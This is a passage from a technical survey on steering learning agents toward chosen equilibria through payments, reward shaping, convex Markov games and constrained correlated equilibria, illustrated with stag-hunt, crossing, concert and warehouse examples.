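- An agent that doesn't play its part gets nothing.

In the stag hunt with payoffs 4, −10, 3 and 1, the range is 14. A lone stag hunter gets $-10 + 14 + \alpha = 4 + \alpha$, the same as when both hunt the stag, while Hare is worth at most 3. The hunters therefore learn to choose Stag, and once both do, neither needs compensation.

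The bonus is necessary in games where an agent is indifferent between the target and another action, but it is an ongoing expense. Suppose each agent's average regret is at most $r$ per round. An agent loses at least $\alpha$ each time it departs from the target, so it departs in at most a fraction $r/\alpha$ of rounds. With two agents, the average payment to each is then at most about $\alpha + Cr/\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces the bonus but allows more departures, and the bound on the payment is lowest when $\alpha$ is proportional to $\sqrt{r}$. For common algorithms $r$ falls as $T^{-1/2}$ over $T$ rounds, so with this choice of $\alpha$ the bounds on the average payment and the share of departures both fall as $T^{-1/4}$. Running the system 10,000 times as long reduces the bound on the average payment tenfold.

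Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove that total payments must still grow without limit. With a fixed total budget $B$, some no-regret learners play a worse equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds. They leave it only when the offered payments would make staying irrational, and each time they choose actions that cost the mediator more than 1/2. They can do this fewer than $2B$ times before the budget runs out, which adds too little regret to violate the no-regret assumption.

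The payments can fade only because the target is an equilibrium without them. To keep both drivers waiting at the crossing, the mediator would have to pay each of them at least 1 in every round forever. It could steer them with fading payments to the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, but it would also have to recommend actions, because that equilibrium involves chance. The paper proves that payments alone can fail for such targets, but that payments with recommendations work for a very broad class of correlated equilibria. Unlike a penalty, this method leaves the equilibria of the original game in place and moves the agents to the chosen one, as density-based selection requires.

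Steering is harder in games with several moves if the mediator sees only what the agents did, not what they would have done in situations that did not arise. In a stag hunt with $n$ players, for example, the mediator can encourage a lone stag hunter without also paying out at the target equilibrium only in certain situations. These arise $1/n$ as often as the others, so the bonus in them must exceed $n/2$. Since $n$ can be arbitrarily large, no constant cap on payments per round works for every game. Steering succeeds if the cap may grow as $T^{1/8}$, but the averages then fall only as $T^{-1/8}$, so reducing them tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds.

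### Steering agents that the designer doesn't know

The payment rule assumes a known game and puts few conditions on how the agents learn. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the game is known. The mediator doesn't know the agents' learning rule, but each update is assumed to depend only on their current policies and rewards. The mediator has one chance to steer the agents, over a fixed number of updates, and weighs the score of the final policy against its total payments. It can score that policy in any way, including by a density error, but the agents may later drift away from the target if it is not an equilibrium without the payments.

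In a stag hunt, the agents' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0, and the mediator did not know which. The table shows how often each of three steering strategies brought the agents within 0.01 of the goal, and how much the mediator paid under each.

| Steering strategy | Slow learners: success | Slow learners: cost | Fast learners: success | Fast learners: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
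| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the speed while steering | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A wrong guess about the agents' learning rule either wastes money or leaves most runs short of the goal. But in a grid-world stag hunt with neural-network agents, a steering strategy based only on the agents' recent behaviour shifted them from hunting hares to hunting the stag.

Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, study the opposite case, in which the mediator doesn't know the agents' payoffs and estimates them with test payments. It offers an agent a bonus for one action over many rounds to find out how much worse that action is than the agent's best one. If the agent takes the action at least three quarters of the time, the bonus exceeds the difference or comes very close to it. If the agent takes it at most a quarter of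 the time, the bonus is below the difference or barely above it. Repeating the test with different bonuses narrows the estimate. The mediator uses about $T^{3/4}$ of its $T$ rounds for these tests and the rest to steer the agents towards the correlated equilibrium that is best by its own objective. That objective can be any function of how the game ends, including whether the run passed through a forbidden state.

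The average shortfall from the best equilibrium falls roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, and payments fall roughly as $T^{-1/8}$. In a stag hunt, simulated agents followed the recommendations almost at once, and most of the remaining time was spent improving the recommendations. The guarantee holds only if agents keep what they learn during tests separate from what they learn while being steered, which is a demanding assumption for a real population. The number of tests can also grow exponentially with the size of the game, and the extension to Markov games remains open.

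Information can partly replace payments. *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) considers two investors who don't know the state of the world, and combines payments with public signals about it from a mediator.

### Rewards that include other agents

A designer who builds only one of the agents can still change that agent's rewards. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) replace agent $i$'s reward with $(1-\alpha) R_i + \alpha R_j$, where $R_j$ is its partner's reward and $\alpha$ now measures concern for the partner. They prove that in a stag hunt, increasing either agent's concern for the other enlarges the set of starting points that lead to Stag/Stag. Above some level of $\alpha$, one agent with this modified reward is enough to make Stag/Stag the only stable outcome.

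With payoffs of 4, −10, 3 and 1, a hunter prefers Stag if the other chooses it with probability above $(11 - 13\alpha)/12$. This threshold is 11/12 for a selfish hunter ($\alpha = 0$) and 3/8 for one who weighs both rewards equally ($\alpha = 1/2$). The table shows how this affects policy-gradient learners with random starting points.

| | Certain to reach Stag/Stag | Certain to reach Hare/Hare | Depends on learning speeds |
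|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 1% | 84% | 15% |
| One prosocial | 5% | 34% | 60% |
| Both prosocial | 39% | 14% | 47% |

In Peysakhovich and Lerer's experiments with a two-player stag hunt, making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. With five agents, the effect of a single prosocial agent depended on which agents played each other. It was large when that agent was at the centre of a star-shaped network, but small when all five played each other. In a game where the lowest effort by any agent determines the group's success, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

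Results also varied in longer games. Making one agent prosocial helped in a harvesting game, where both players gain if they let plants ripen. It helped little in a grid-world hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. During random exploration, the chased agent usually meets the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away.

Stag/Stag is an equilibrium of the original game, so changing the rewards only affects whether the agents reach it. At the crossing, prosocial rewards have the same problem as a penalty. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/5, Wait/Wait becomes an equilibrium, but a selfish driver would still gain by going. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in games of this kind. Prosocial rewards, like the payoff-based selection rules, don't help the blocked ambulance.

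Inequity aversion adds a fairness term to the rewards instead. Hughes and colleagues used it in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), building on an economic model by Fehr and Schmidt. For two agents, the modified reward is

$$r_i - \mu \max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \nu \max(r_i - r_j, 0),$$

where $\mu$ is the weight on being behind (envy) and $\nu$ the weight on being ahead (guilt). Guilt helped agents share the work of cleaning a river. Envy helped protect a common orchard, because envious agents punished those who took too much.

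At the crossing, guilt encourages drivers to wait, while envy discourages it. A driver that goes alone gets $7 - 5\nu$, where $\nu$ is the guilt weight, and one that gives way gets $2 - 5\mu$, where $\mu$ is the envy weight. Guilt above 0.2 makes Wait/Wait an equilibrium. Envy above 0.4 makes giving way worse than crashing, because both drivers get the same reward in a crash. With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.1$, going is better whatever the other driver does, so the only equilibrium is a crash in every encounter. A fairness term can thus lead agents to violate a safety requirement. Comparing rewards over time makes this less likely, because drivers who take turns are then roughly equal. Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

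### Shaping that keeps the equilibria

Potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the equilibria. The designer gives each state a number $h(s)$, called its potential (unrelated to the function $\Phi$ above), and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run, each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, and only $-h(s^0)$ remains. Every action value $Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$ therefore falls by the same $h(s)$, whatever the action. Regret is a difference between action values in one state, so it stays exactly as it was, and the game keeps all its Nash and correlated equilibria.

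Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. Suppose the stag hunt leads to one of four outcome states, and the game ends one step later. The designer gives the Stag/Stag state a potential of 20 and every other state 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, arriving there adds 19.8 to the reward, and leaving subtracts 20, which is worth 19.8 at the time of the hunt. An agent that starts with all its value estimates at zero hasn't yet learned about the later penalty, so Stag/Stag seems worth 23.8. If the other hunter is equally likely to choose either action, Stag then seems worth 6.9 on average, compared with 2 for Hare. By the time the estimates are correct, both hunters may already be choosing Stag, and neither would gain by switching alone.

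The effect of shaping depends on the learning algorithm. An agent that learns from the total reward of complete runs counts the bonus and the penalty together, so shaping doesn't change its preferences. Even when shaping does have an effect, the result may not be better. Mguni and colleagues chose incentives that change the equilibria partly because potential-based shaping doesn't guarantee convergence to more efficient ones. For a designer with a density requirement, shaping can at most make agents more likely to find an equilibrium that already meets it.

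## Rewarding the whole pattern of visits

A designer can't express a fairness requirement with a fixed reward or penalty for each visit to a state. Suppose the designer wants equal time in two states, and gives a reward of $x$ for each visit to $s_1$ and $y$ for each visit to $s_2$. With 100 discounted visits in total, a policy that always stays in $s_1$ collects $100x$, and one that always stays in $s_2$ collects $100y$. An even split collects $50x + 50y$, the average of the two. An average of two numbers is never higher than both, so no choice of $x$ and $y$ makes the even split better than both extremes.

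The designer can instead subtract the squared gap $(d_1 - d_2)^2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two states' shares of all visits. The penalty for a visit then depends on how often the game visits each state. If the game spends 80% of its time in $s_1$, the gap is 0.6, and extra time there carries a penalty of $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ per unit. At an even split, a little extra time in either state carries no penalty. If the game spends 20% of its time in $s_1$, extra time there brings a reward of 1.2 per unit.

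### Convex Markov games

Gemp and colleagues introduced convex Markov games for preferences of this kind. Each agent $i$ has a utility $u_i(\mu_i, \pi_{-i})$, where $\mu_i(s, a_i)$ is the occupancy measure for the agent's own actions, scaled to sum to 1. The utility must be concave in $\mu_i$, meaning that the average of two occupancy measures has a utility at least as high as the average of their utilities. ("Convex" refers to the loss, which is the negative of the utility.) If every utility is linear in $\mu_i$, the game is an ordinary Markov game.

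In most of their examples, the utility is the usual expected reward plus one extra term:

| Aim | Extra term |
|---|---|
| Varied behaviour | $+\tau H(\mu_i)$, where $H$ is entropy |
| Imitation | $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu_i \,\Vert\, \mu_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $\mu_i^{\text{ref}}$ describes the behaviour to imitate |
| Fairness | minus the squared gap between two states' shares |
| Safety | minus a charge on time above a limit |

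As with reward modification, an equilibrium of the changed game may not be an equilibrium of the original. The agents also choose independently, so they cannot coordinate through a device like a traffic light. Gemp and colleagues leave defining a correlated equilibrium for these games to future work. Because the terms depend on expected visits, there is no fairness penalty for a policy like Repeat, in which a single coin flip decides which driver goes every time.

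### Equilibria without value functions

Gemp and colleagues prove that every convex Markov game has a pure Nash equilibrium. "Pure" means that each agent commits to one policy, though that policy may choose actions at random. With a mixed strategy, an agent would pick a policy at random before the game starts, and learning a distribution over policies would be much harder in practice.

The usual proof for Markov games relies on value functions, which give the expected reward from a state onward. Convex utilities generally don't have them. Suppose a coin flip sends an agent permanently to the left or right wing of a building. Each wing has a red room and a blue room, and the designer wants equal time in red and blue. If the agent would choose red in the left wing, its best choice in the right wing is blue, and vice versa. The best behaviour in the right wing therefore depends on what the agent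 would have done in the left wing, which it can no longer reach. As a result, Q-learning and other methods that work backwards from the value of the next state don't apply directly.

The usual proof also requires each agent's best responses to form a convex set. These responses form one when written as occupancy measures but not as policies. Gemp and colleagues show that the set of best-response policies can still shrink continuously to a single point, which is enough for a more general theorem.

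Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, give a simpler proof that equilibria exist. It uses a procedure in which each agent takes a policy-gradient step, then moves to the nearest valid policy. They show that the equilibria are exactly the joint policies that this procedure leaves unchanged, because an agent that can't gain from a small change in its policy can't gain from a large one either. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one such joint policy exists. The proof assumes that the game visits every state with positive probability whatever the agents do, so it doesn't cover games in which agents can avoid a dangerous state entirely.

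The paper also claims that there is always a Markov perfect equilibrium, a joint policy that is an equilibrium from every starting state. A fairness term can make this impossible, even with a single agent. Suppose there are two states, and the agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other. Its only aim is to minimise the squared gap. If it starts in $s_1$, the first visit counts towards $s_1$, so the agent must leave $s_1$ with a slightly higher probability than it leaves $s_2$. The difference must be $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the agent starts in $s_2$, the difference must go the other way, so no single policy is optimal from both states. The proof finds a policy for one starting state at a time and doesn't show that the same policy works for all of them.

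### A gradient that bounds exploitability

Finding an equilibrium of a convex Markov game is at least as hard as in an ordinary Markov game, so Gemp and colleagues look for an approximate one. They measure the error by exploitability, the most that any agent can gain by switching policy alone. Calculating it exactly means solving a convex optimisation problem for each agent, so they minimise a cheaper upper bound instead. For agent $i$, the possible gain $\epsilon_i$ satisfies

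$$\epsilon_i(\pi) \le \tau \ln\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}_i|\big) + \sqrt{2}\,\big\lVert \Pi_i \nabla u_i^{\tau} \big\rVert .$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}_i|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $u_i^{\tau}$ is the agent's utility plus an entropy bonus $\tau H(\mu_i)$. The gradient $\nabla u_i^{\tau}$ gives the direction in which this utility rises fastest, and the projection $\Pi_i$ removes any part of it that would violate the flow constraints. The bound has a short derivation:

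1. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the gain from moving to another table is at most the gradient times the change in the table.
2. Both tables satisfy the flow constraints, so only the projected part of the gradient matters.
3. Two tables of probabilities are never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, which gives the second term of the bound.
4. The entropy bonus is worth at most $\tau \ln(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}_i|)$, which gives the first term.

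Without the entropy bonus, the bound can be useless at the policies a designer wants to find. Suppose driver 2 always goes at the crossing, so driver 1 gets 2 for waiting and 0 for going. Always waiting is optimal for driver 1, but the gradient still points towards more waiting, and the bound on driver 1's possible gain is 2. With the bonus at $\tau = 0.2$, the projected gradient is zero when driver 1 goes with probability 0.00005. The bound is then 0.14, and the actual possible gain is 0.0001.

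The method adds up the squared lengths of all agents' projected gradients and reduces this sum by gradient descent on their policies. In most of the experiments it also lowers $\tau$ in stages. Gemp and colleagues give no convergence guarantee, and because the sum isn't convex, the descent can stop at a poor local minimum. Similar methods for simpler games start from an easily found equilibrium at high $\tau$, but in a convex Markov game even that equilibrium can be hard to compute. The method also needs to know the transition probabilities and control all the agents' policies during the computation. A designer can check the result by calculating its exact exploitability. In a test where two agents had to pass through a narrow doorway to reach a shared goal, each ended with a utility of 24.5, and the exploitability was 1.7, or about 7% of that utility.

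### Equal attendance with many missed evenings

For fairness, Gemp and colleagues use a repeated game in which two players choose each evening between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If they meet at Bach, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 2. If they meet at Stravinsky, the payoffs are reversed, and if they miss each other, both get 0. The state records the previous evening's choices. Each player's utility includes a penalty equal to the squared gap between the share of evenings they meet at Bach and the share they meet at Stravinsky.

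In all ten trials, which started from random policies, each player ended up choosing its favourite 60% of the time, whatever had happened the evening before. Exploitability was at most 0.000025. The attendance gap was about as small, so the outcome is almost perfectly fair by the designer's measure.

It is also wasteful, because the players miss each other on 52% of evenings. They meet at each concert with probability $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so each gets an average of $0.24 \times 3 + 0.24 \times 2 = 1.2$ per evening. If they alternated between Bach and Stravinsky, each would get about 2.5. Discounting would then create a gap of at most 0.005, so the penalty would be at most 0.000025.

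Alternating is also an equilibrium of the game with the penalty, provided that the players have a rule for the evening after they miss each other, such as both choosing Bach. Leaving the pattern costs a player at least 2 in missed payoff, and the penalty is too small to make up for this. Even the least fair pattern is an equilibrium:

| Behaviour | Payoffs per evening before the penalty | Attendance gap | Equilibrium with the penalty? |
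|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 3, 2 | about 1 | Yes |
| Own favourite 60% of the time | 1.2, 1.2 | 0 | Yes |
| Alternate | about 2.5 each | at most 0.005 | Yes |

If player 1 always chooses Bach, player 2 can reduce the gap only by staying away. Each evening it does so, it loses 2 in payoff and reduces its penalty by slightly less than 2. If the penalty's weight were doubled, player 2's best response would be to miss about half the concerts, which the designer would not want. The penalty depends only on the balance between the two concerts, so the players can also reduce it by meeting less often.

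The method probably missed the better equilibrium because Gemp and colleagues set $\tau$ to zero. With that setting, the projected gradients vanish only if every player is indifferent between all its actions in every state. The players are indifferent when both choose their favourite 60% of the time, but not when they alternate, because each would lose by breaking the pattern. Gemp and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to the even attendance.

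### Fast moves in a warehouse

In the safety experiment, two robots collect packages at a shared pickup point and take them to separate drop-off points. They can move slowly or fast, and moving fast while both are at the pickup point is dangerous. A fast drop-off earns 2 and a slow one earns 1, so the robots have a reason to hurry. The safety term for robot $i$ is

$$-100 \cdot \max\big(0,\ \mu_i(\text{both at pickup}, \text{fast}) - 0.10\big).$$

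Fast moves at the shared pickup point carry no penalty if they take up at most 10% of the robot's time, but anything beyond that is heavily penalized.

When both robots were at the pickup point, they moved fast 69% of the time without the safety term and 42% of the time with it. The 10% limit is a share of all time, so with the term the robots meet it if they spend less than about 24% of their time there together, since $0.42 \times 0.24 \approx 0.10$. Gemp and colleagues do not report this share, but the transition probabilities in their appendix imply that it is about 20%. Fast moves at the shared pickup point would therefore take up about 8.5% of each robot's time with the safety term and 15% without it.

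These estimates are uncertain because the probabilities in the appendix contain an error. If one robot is fast and the other slow, the probabilities of the outcomes where at least one of them leaves the pickup point add up to 1.2, so the probability that both stay would have to be −0.2. If the experiment used the same numbers, its results describe a game that can't exist, and the percentages are only a rough guide. The equilibrium was also less precise with the safety term, where exploitability reached 0.034, compared with 0.001 without it.

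The term also applies to each robot's own fast moves, although the danger comes from both robots moving fast together. If the robots choose independently with the same probability, adding the term reduces the share of their joint visits to the pickup point in which both are fast from 48% to 18%. But a robot would receive the same penalty if its partner were always slow.

### Fading a term out

In the attendance and warehouse experiments, the extra term is part of the final game. Gemp and colleagues also use temporary terms, which influence learning and then fade out, so that the agents end at an approximate equilibrium of the original game. They test this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the players remember the previous round. Each player gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0.

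The first temporary term is an entropy bonus on the occupancy measure. Its weight starts at 1 and is repeatedly divided by ten. The second term penalises departures from the behaviour of people who played the same kind of game in experiments by Romero and Rosokha. The table shows the probability of cooperating after each possible previous round.

| Previous round (own move, partner's move) | Entropy bonus, faded out | Human players | Pull towards human play, faded out |
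|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Defect, defect | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Payoff per round | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

Gemp and colleagues also tested two other methods, and both ended with the players always defecting, for 0.33 per round. One of them, a standard solver for Markov games, also fades out a term that favours randomness. Gemp and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of entropy. Entropy of the policy rewards random choices in each state, whereas entropy of the occupancy measure also rewards visiting every state, including the one that follows mutual cooperation. By the time this bonus has faded, the players have settled on policies that respond to cooperation by cooperating.

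However, the resulting equilibria are fragile. Against the policy in the first column of probabilities, a player gets about 0.47 per round whether it always cooperates or always defects, so it neither gains nor loses by deviating. If it switched to always defecting, it would keep its own payoff but reduce its partner's to 0.27. The equilibria also aren't the best available. According to Gemp and colleagues, the classic strategy of repeating a move after a good result and changing it after a bad one gives each player 0.67.

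The pull towards human play produced a policy close to the human one but much nearer to an equilibrium. Gemp and colleagues report an exploitability of 0.00014, compared with 0.47 for the human policy. The 0.47 can't be a gain per round on the scale of the payoffs in the table, since a player would have to earn 0.93 per round against the human policy. The best response to the human probabilities in the table is to always cooperate, which earns about 0.51, or 0.05 more than the human policy earns against itself. Even if the human policy's exploitability is taken as 0.05, the learned policy is several hundred times less exploitable.

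Fading out an entropy bonus doesn't always lead to a new equilibrium. In a game where three people decide each night whether to go to a bar that is unpleasant when all three are there, the method found the standard symmetric equilibrium, in which each goes with probability 0.71. In a three-player game about contributing to a shared fund, it found strategies in which players contribute more often when the others do, but these earned them only 0.03 each, compared with 0 if nobody contributes. The designer can't choose which equilibrium the temporary bonus leads to, and nothing enforces the original aim once the bonus is gone.

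A permanent term has a different drawback, which is that the players settle away from an equilibrium of the original game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, suppose defecting adds 1/3 to a player's reward whatever the other player does. With a permanent entropy bonus of weight 0.1, each player would still cooperate 3.4% of the time, and could gain 0.011 in the original game by always defecting. Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, observed the same effect in repeated rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action. When they kept a small stabilising term in the objective, exploitability fell towards a positive number instead of zero. A larger weight sped up convergence but left the players further from an equilibrium.

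### What the learning guarantees cover

Kalogiannis and colleagues prove the first convergence guarantees for convex Markov games, in the two-player zero-sum case. Each player follows its own policy gradient. In one version the players take turns updating, and in the other, one player nearly finishes adapting before its opponent updates again. The stabilising term gives one player a unique best response that shifts only gradually as the opponent changes. Greater accuracy requires a smaller weight on this term. The turn-taking version is guaranteed to reach exploitability $\epsilon$ within a number of steps proportional to $1/\epsilon^6$, so halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the bound by 64.

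This result is of limited use for choosing among equilibria, because every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives each player the same utility. The theorem also does not cover the attendance and warehouse games, which are not zero-sum because a penalty lowers both players' utilities.

Barakat and colleagues cover games with any number of agents, and let an agent's utility depend on the other agents' occupancy measures as well as its own. A team of robots can then have the shared aim that their combined visits match a target pattern, even if no single robot's visits do. The learning method doesn't need to know the transition probabilities:

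1. The agents play several runs with their current policies and estimate how often each of them visits each state and takes each action.
2. They share these estimates if their utilities depend on one another's visits.
3. Each agent calculates how much its utility would change with a little more of each state and action, and uses these numbers as temporary rewards.
4. Each agent takes an ordinary policy-gradient step with these rewards, and the process starts again.

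In the attendance game, for example, step 3 would lower the reward for meeting at Bach whenever the players had met there more often than at Stravinsky.

The convergence guarantee requires a potential game, in which one function tracks every agent's gain from changing its policy alone. The method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps with exact gradients, or $1/\epsilon^5$ observations if the agents have to estimate the gradients from their own runs. Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that the potential condition is restrictive unless all agents have the same utility. If utilities differ, it can require, for example, that the agents' actions don't affect the next state.

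They tested the method on three agents in a five-by-five grid. When the agents had to match a target pattern of visits as a team, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target fell from 1.86 to 0.004 in 190 steps. When they had to spread visits as evenly as possible, the entropy reached 4.82, close to the maximum of 4.83 for 25 cells and five actions. In both tasks the agents shared one objective, so their interests never conflicted. The theorem guarantees only some approximate equilibrium, which may be a poor one, as in the stag hunt.

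## Setting limits on visits

In the warehouse experiment, the safety term charged the robots for fast moves above a 10% limit, but they could still exceed the limit if the extra deliveries were worth the charge. A constrained method instead accepts only policies that stay within a fixed limit. The formal setting is a constrained Markov game, which adds one or more cost functions $c(s,a)$ to a Markov game and sets a limit $\alpha$ on each expected total:

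$$\sum_{s,a} \rho^{\pi}(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le \alpha$$

If the cost is 1 in every forbidden state and 0 elsewhere, the left side of the inequality is the safety error. A fairness limit requires two such inequalities, one for each set of states that might be visited too often.

A limit can work in two ways. The designer can reject equilibria of the original game that break the limit, or can impose the limit on the agents themselves, so that they may not deviate to a policy that breaks it.

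### A floor on waiting

Suppose the designer of the crossing wants both drivers to wait in at least 60% of encounters. In any correlated equilibrium, both drivers wait at most half the time, so no equilibrium meets the requirement under the first meaning. Density-based selection minimises the shortfall, so it still returns the equilibrium in which both wait 50% of the time. A designer can therefore use selection to find the smallest achievable error before setting a threshold.

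Now suppose the floor binds the drivers. A device recommends Wait/Wait 60% of the time and each one-sided outcome 20% of the time. A driver told to wait knows that the other waits with probability $0.6/0.8 = 0.75$. Waiting is then worth $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 2 = 5$ and going is worth $0.75 \times 7 = 5.25$, so this is not a correlated equilibrium of the original game. But a driver that goes when told to wait, even occasionally, pushes Wait/Wait below 60%. It could make up for this by sometimes waiting when told to go, but it would then lose three times as much as it gained by going. Neither driver has a profitable deviation that respects the floor, so the advice is stable.

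The same argument works for any floor above 50%. The table shows how often both drivers can wait under each approach.

| Floor for Wait/Wait | Keep only equilibria that meet the floor | Minimise the shortfall | Forbid deviations that break the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% to 50% | 40% to 50% | 40% to 50% |
| 60% | No equilibrium | 50% | 60% |
| 100% | No equilibrium | 50% | 100% |

### Equilibria outside the ordinary set

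The joint policies in the last column are constrained correlated equilibria, meaning that each respects the limit and no agent has a profitable deviation that also respects it. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) defines the concept for one-shot games and shows that such an equilibrium can lie outside the set of ordinary correlated equilibria. A limit removes deviations as well as joint policies, so a policy that was unstable because of a removed deviation can become stable. Every ordinary equilibrium that meets the limit remains an equilibrium.

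The main example is a game of chicken that pays 8 each if both players are peaceful and 0 each if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 10 and the other gets 3. Without a limit, a correlated equilibrium can give both players at most 7.14 each. With a floor of 12 on the total payoff, some constrained equilibria give each player 7.70. One of them, with rounded probabilities, recommends peace to both players 79.8% of the time and each one-sided outcome 10.1% of the time. A player could then get about 9 by always being aggressive, but the total would fall to 11.7, below the floor. Doing the opposite of every recommendation would give a player about 8.8, but the total would be 11.99, still just below the floor. With a floor of 15, no ordinary equilibrium qualifies, but constrained equilibria still exist.

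The constrained equilibria no longer form a convex set, so the average of two of them may not be one. They are also harder to check for, because the regret condition for an ordinary correlated equilibrium considers one recommendation at a time and can miss a profitable deviation that involves several. In one example from Boufous and colleagues, a player that disobeys only one of its two recommendations either loses or breaks the limit, but it gains 0.67 by disobeying both. Learning algorithms that rely on ordinary regret therefore don't carry over directly.

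The definition also depends on whether agents may deviate at random. With a floor of 14 on the total, Boufous and colleagues count permanent peace as an equilibrium, because a player that turned aggressive would reduce the total from 16 to 13, below the floor. But a player that was aggressive two thirds of the time would reduce it only to 14, which is allowed, and would gain 1.33. *On characterization and existence of constrained correlated equilibria in Markov games* (Ni, Maddux and Kamgarpour, 2025) allows random deviations, so its concept is stricter, and the table above uses that version. The paper also proves that in games with a fixed number of rounds, it is enough to check random deviations that depend only on the current state, the time step and the recommendation, because an agent gains nothing more by also using the history.

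### Who enforces the limit

At the crossing, a driver told to wait would still get 0.25 more by going, so something other than the payoffs has to stop the driver. Boufous and colleagues mention agreements, self-restriction and regulation, but do not model enforcement.

The limit is hard to enforce because it applies to a probability, so one encounter in which a driver goes doesn't prove that anybody broke the rule. Telling a Wait/Wait share of 57% from one of 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,000 encounters. A regulator that also sees the device's recommendations can detect disobedience immediately.

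Another option is to pay each driver 1/3 whenever both wait. A driver told to wait then does as well by waiting as by going, so the 60% policy becomes an ordinary correlated equilibrium of the changed game. This turns the limit into a form of reward modification, which works only while the payments continue. A company that trains all its agents can instead exclude forbidden policies during training.

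### When a constrained equilibrium exists

In optimisation, Slater's condition holds when some solution meets every limit with room to spare. Games with limits usually need a stronger version, in which each agent has a response that meets its own limits with room to spare, whatever the other agents do. Altman and Shwartz proved in 2000 that constrained Markov games have a Nash equilibrium under this condition.

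A 5% limit on crashes at the crossing satisfies the strong condition, because a driver who always waits never crashes. A 60% floor on Wait/Wait doesn't satisfy it, because a driver can't make both wait if the other driver always goes.

Ni and colleagues show that when each agent has its own limit, an equilibrium may not exist without the strong condition. In their example, two agents both get 1 if agent 1 plays action 1 and agent 2 plays action 2, and 0 otherwise. Agent 1's limit requires both agents to play action 1 at least half the time. Agent 2's limit requires the rewarded combination at least a third of the time. Under any joint policy that meets both limits, agent 2 can gain by playing action 2 whenever the device recommends action 1. This breaks agent 1's limit, which doesn't apply to agent 2. If both limits applied to both agents, an even split between the rewarded combination and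 both playing action 1 would be an equilibrium.

For shared limits, Ni and colleagues replace the strong condition with a weaker one. Whenever a joint policy exactly meets a limit, every agent must be able to randomise over all its possible responses to the advice, giving each a positive probability, without breaking any limit. This can hold even if only one joint policy is permitted, such as one that gives each of four outcomes probability 1/4. But it fails for the 60% floor at the crossing. Suppose driver 1 always waits and driver 2 goes 40% of the time. If driver 1 sometimes goes, the share of Wait/Wait falls below 60%. The game still has a constrained equilibrium under this floor, so the weaker condition isn't always necessary for one to exist.

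The proof of their theorem also has a gap. It finds a point in the union of several sets, one for each agent, which guarantees that at least one agent can't gain by deviating but doesn't rule out gains for the others. Boufous and colleagues' existence theorem for one-shot games requires only that the permitted distributions form a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set. Its proof uses a fixed-point theorem that requires a continuous function, but the function in the proof can jump when a deviation becomes permitted. Both theorems may still be true, but these proofs don't establish them.

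Ni and colleagues leave the Nash case with shared limits open. In *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) claim that one-shot games have an equilibrium if utilities and limits are concave in each player's own strategy and, whenever a limit is tight, each player can loosen it by changing its own strategy. These assumptions are not enough. Suppose two players each pick a point in a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and the inner product of the two points must be at least 0.1. Each player's payoff is the inner product of its own point with the other's point after a quarter turn, so each wants to be a quarter turn ahead of the other. This game meets all the assumptions, but it has no equilibrium, because wherever the points are, at least one player can gain by moving slightly ahead of the other without breaking the limit.

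Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, note that an exact stationary Nash equilibrium may not exist when the state space is infinite. They prove that an approximate one always exists under a form of Slater's condition, though it may exceed the limits by a small amount.

Proving that a constrained Nash equilibrium exists is much simpler in potential games with shared limits. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the permitted policy with the highest potential $\Phi$ is such an equilibrium. Any permitted change that benefited the agent making it would also raise $\Phi$, which is already as high as the limits allow.

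### A price on violations

The usual way to solve a problem with limits is the Lagrangian method, which replaces each limit with a price. For a single limit in a potential game, the agents maximise

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \Phi(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(\alpha - V^c(\pi)\big),$$

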